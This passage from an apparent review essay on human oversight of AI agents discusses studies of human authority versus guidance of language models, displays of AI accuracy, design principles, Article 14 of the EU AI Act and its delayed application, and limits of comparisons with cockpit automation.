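High automation and high control can therefore coexist here at the level of the whole job. The developer sets the goal and the limits, and can discard the result. She has much less control over the choices in between, and a bad choice may stay in the program because she never learned of it. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) define agency as the intention behind an action and control as the practical means of carrying it out. In their terms, the developer keeps most of the agency but gives up much of the control.

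A machine can also act too fast for the person's authority to matter. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses Shneiderman's framework to criticise trading algorithms that could disrupt a market before any trader had time to react. Unlike a trading algorithm or an autopilot, a coding agent can usually stop and wait without causing harm. A developer who takes over from it may be as far out of the loop as Bainbridge's plant operator, but she can take several hours to catch up.

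### Who places the order

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared having final authority over a language model with guiding it occasionally. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they had to keep a shop supplied with one product, earning money on each sale and paying to store unsold stock. Each was meant to play three games with different products, one under each of three arrangements in random order, though some didn't finish.

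In one arrangement, a standard formula recommended an order and participants decided how much to buy. In another, they also saw a language model's recommendation and its written reasons before deciding. In the third, the model placed the orders itself, and the game paused every four periods so participants could type advice to it. The researchers also ran the formula and the model without people. They converted profits to a score, with higher scores being better.

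| Who placed the order | Help or guidance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Formula only | 0.466 |
| Person | Formula, model's recommendation and reasons | 0.534 |
| Model | Formula, and a person's advice every four periods | 0.464 |
| Model | Formula only | 0.482 |
| Formula | None | 0.376 |

People who made the final order with the model's help scored about 15% higher than those who guided the model, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The model scored slightly better alone than with guidance, so guidance brought no visible benefit.

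The guides seem to have had ideas to contribute. Their messages pointed out recent changes in demand and the seasons in which a product sells, the same points on which people with final authority departed from the model's advice. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit. The model sometimes failed to account for this and ordered too little, and people with final authority corrected it by ordering more. A guide who noticed the same problem might have had to wait for the next pause and then rely on the model to turn her message into the right number.

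The result favours leaving the final decision with a person, but the two arrangements differed in more than who had authority. People who placed the orders had to think about every period, while guides could ignore three out of every four. A version that paused every period would show how much of the gap came from less frequent attention. The experiment also can't show whether the model's reasons helped, because participants received them together with its recommendation. They always saw the recommendation before ordering, unlike the sleep scorers who first marked a recording alone. Baek and colleagues accept that a stronger model, or a better way of passing on advice, could narrow the gap or reverse it.

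They also estimated how many people did better with the model than either would have done alone. Nobody played the same game both with and without the model, so they compared groups. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less without the model's help, even if each were given the higher of their own score and the model's. If only 30% of those who had its help score 0.5 or less, at least 40% must have gained. The largest such gap was between 30% and 60%, depending on the game. With only about 20 people in each group, chance alone can produce a sizeable gap, so the true minimum may be lower.

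Stock control is unusually well suited to final human authority because the player chooses one number each period and soon learns what customers bought. The developer with 600 steps can't work this way, and her position is closer to the guide's. The poor result for guidance is therefore more relevant to long-running agents than the good result for final authority.

### Telling people where an AI is weak

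People who can't check everything need to know what to check. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about an AI's strengths and weaknesses would help. Their 272 participants used facts such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

The researchers trained a second, simpler program to predict when the AI would be wrong. This program grouped people with similar cases, and the screen showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group beside each suggestion, for example "82.5%".

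| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| The suggestion, and a statement that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The suggestion, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The suggestion, and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI, and the researchers had recruited that comparison group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. The gain was also small. The best group averaged 33 of the 40 cases right, and anyone who copied the AI every time would have got 32.

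The results were more informative when the AI was wrong. Behzad and colleagues had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a low confidence or accuracy figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the suggestion, those who saw either figure followed fewer of the mistakes with low figures and more of those with high figures. Information about the AI's weaknesses therefore influenced which suggestions people doubted, even when it was misleading. The researchers suggest that showing accuracy on similar cases calibrated trust slightly better than showing confidence, but the difference wasn't significant. Neither figure made participants feel that they understood the AI better.

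This AI was a conventional classifier that made one prediction at a time, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents. Thousands of people similar to the one on the screen are easy to find, but it is much harder to say which past jobs resemble moving this company's billing program. An average for the whole job also wouldn't tell the developer which of the 600 steps to inspect.

### What the recent reviews reuse

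Research on agents draws heavily on older work. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 106 papers and derived 14 design principles, several of which cockpit researchers would recognize. Under these principles, designers should tell users what an agent can and can't do before they start, make its intentions visible, and let people and agents negotiate who is in control as the task and its risks change. Users should also be able to override the agent at any point. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) reuses Endsley's three levels of situation awareness as levels of transparency, much as the SAT model does.

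| Older idea | How recent work reuses it | What a test on agents would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consent is weak when people can't check the action | Mirsky and colleagues warn about repeated approval requests | How many harmful steps people catch as requests multiply |
| Authority should move as circumstances change | Zhu and colleagues call for negotiated control | Whether people keep track of who is deciding what over a long job |
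| People need the machine's state, reasons and expected results | Li and colleagues use these as three levels of transparency | Whether reasons in prose help people reject faulty work |
| People can delegate within limits | Mirsky and colleagues would extend limits from drone planning to an agent's tools and resources | Whether users can foresee the limits that an open-ended job needs |

The first and last rows rest on general arguments from earlier research. For the others, much of the evidence comes from machines with narrower jobs. Zhu and colleagues note that earlier guidelines were written for bounded tasks such as search and recommendation, but the collection they assembled themselves includes negotiation games, tutors and conversational characters for teenagers with autism. They also applied their principles to nine current agents, which can show whether an agent follows the principles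 but not whether its users work better as a result. The displays that automated cars use to signal to people outside are well studied, but Li and colleagues say it is unclear whether even these will work for household robots.

Pooling the existing studies won't easily fill these gaps, because a reviewer can't judge the effect of transparency from studies that don't report who could see the AI's output. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on "human–AI teaming" and found that the label covered anything from one person taking advice to a hospital team coordinating around an AI. Only 20 of the papers specified who could see the output. They selected the papers to bring out such differences, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

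### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law has adopted the idea that a person needs both information and authority. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
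- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The first three concern transparency and its effect on the overseer, and the last two concern decision control. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action in advance, except in remote biometric identification, for example by face, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt from this requirement.

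All five duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers to work out how much an overseer must be able to see. A safe halt may also be hard to design. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave customer records split between two systems, so besides a stop button, the developer would need a way to finish or reverse the move.

The AI Act uses the term *automation bias* for relying too much on a machine. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. The cockpit experiments support the point about causes, since a pilot who knows about overreliance can still miss a change that the display doesn't highlight.

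Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems of a type already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that regularly replaces the model inside its product may therefore lose the exemption, depending on what counts as a significant change.

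### The case against the cockpit analogy

Pilots hold licences and train on a particular aircraft, while anyone can start using an AI assistant without training. The law may not close this gap, because the European Union has amended the AI Act's literacy rule so that companies must support their staff's learning but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Remedies that depend on training, such as practising a takeover, may therefore fail to reach most users of agents. The older findings about human limits are more likely to apply to these users. If airline pilots missed faults in a plan they had to approve, a lack of training won't help other people catch more. Some users do have relevant expertise, however, and the developer may know her billing program better than a pilot knows the logic of VNAV.

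Olson and Sarter could count missed conflicts because a clearance and a set of flight rules defined what the aircraft should do. When someone asks an agent to improve a website, there may be no agreed right answer, and she may discover what she wanted only when she sees the result. A rule of consent is harder to apply here because she has no standard to compare the plan with. Experiments are also harder to run because the researcher has to decide what counts as a fault. However, a user can discuss what she wants with an agent, which no pilot could do with an autopilot. Mirsky and colleagues point out the danger that an agent can sound warm and confident whether or not it is competent.

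The objection about changing models may be the most serious. An airline pilot can spend years learning how one flight management system behaves, but a software company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The agent may then succeed at tasks it used to fail and make new errors elsewhere, though its interface looks the same. In one of their principles, Zhu and colleagues put consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy, because people can adapt to errors they can predict. A developer who has learned to check an agent's database commands closely and skim its tests may be looking in the wrong place after an update. Her employer could measure how many faults she and her colleagues catch, as an airline might in a simulator, but would have to repeat the measurement with each new model.
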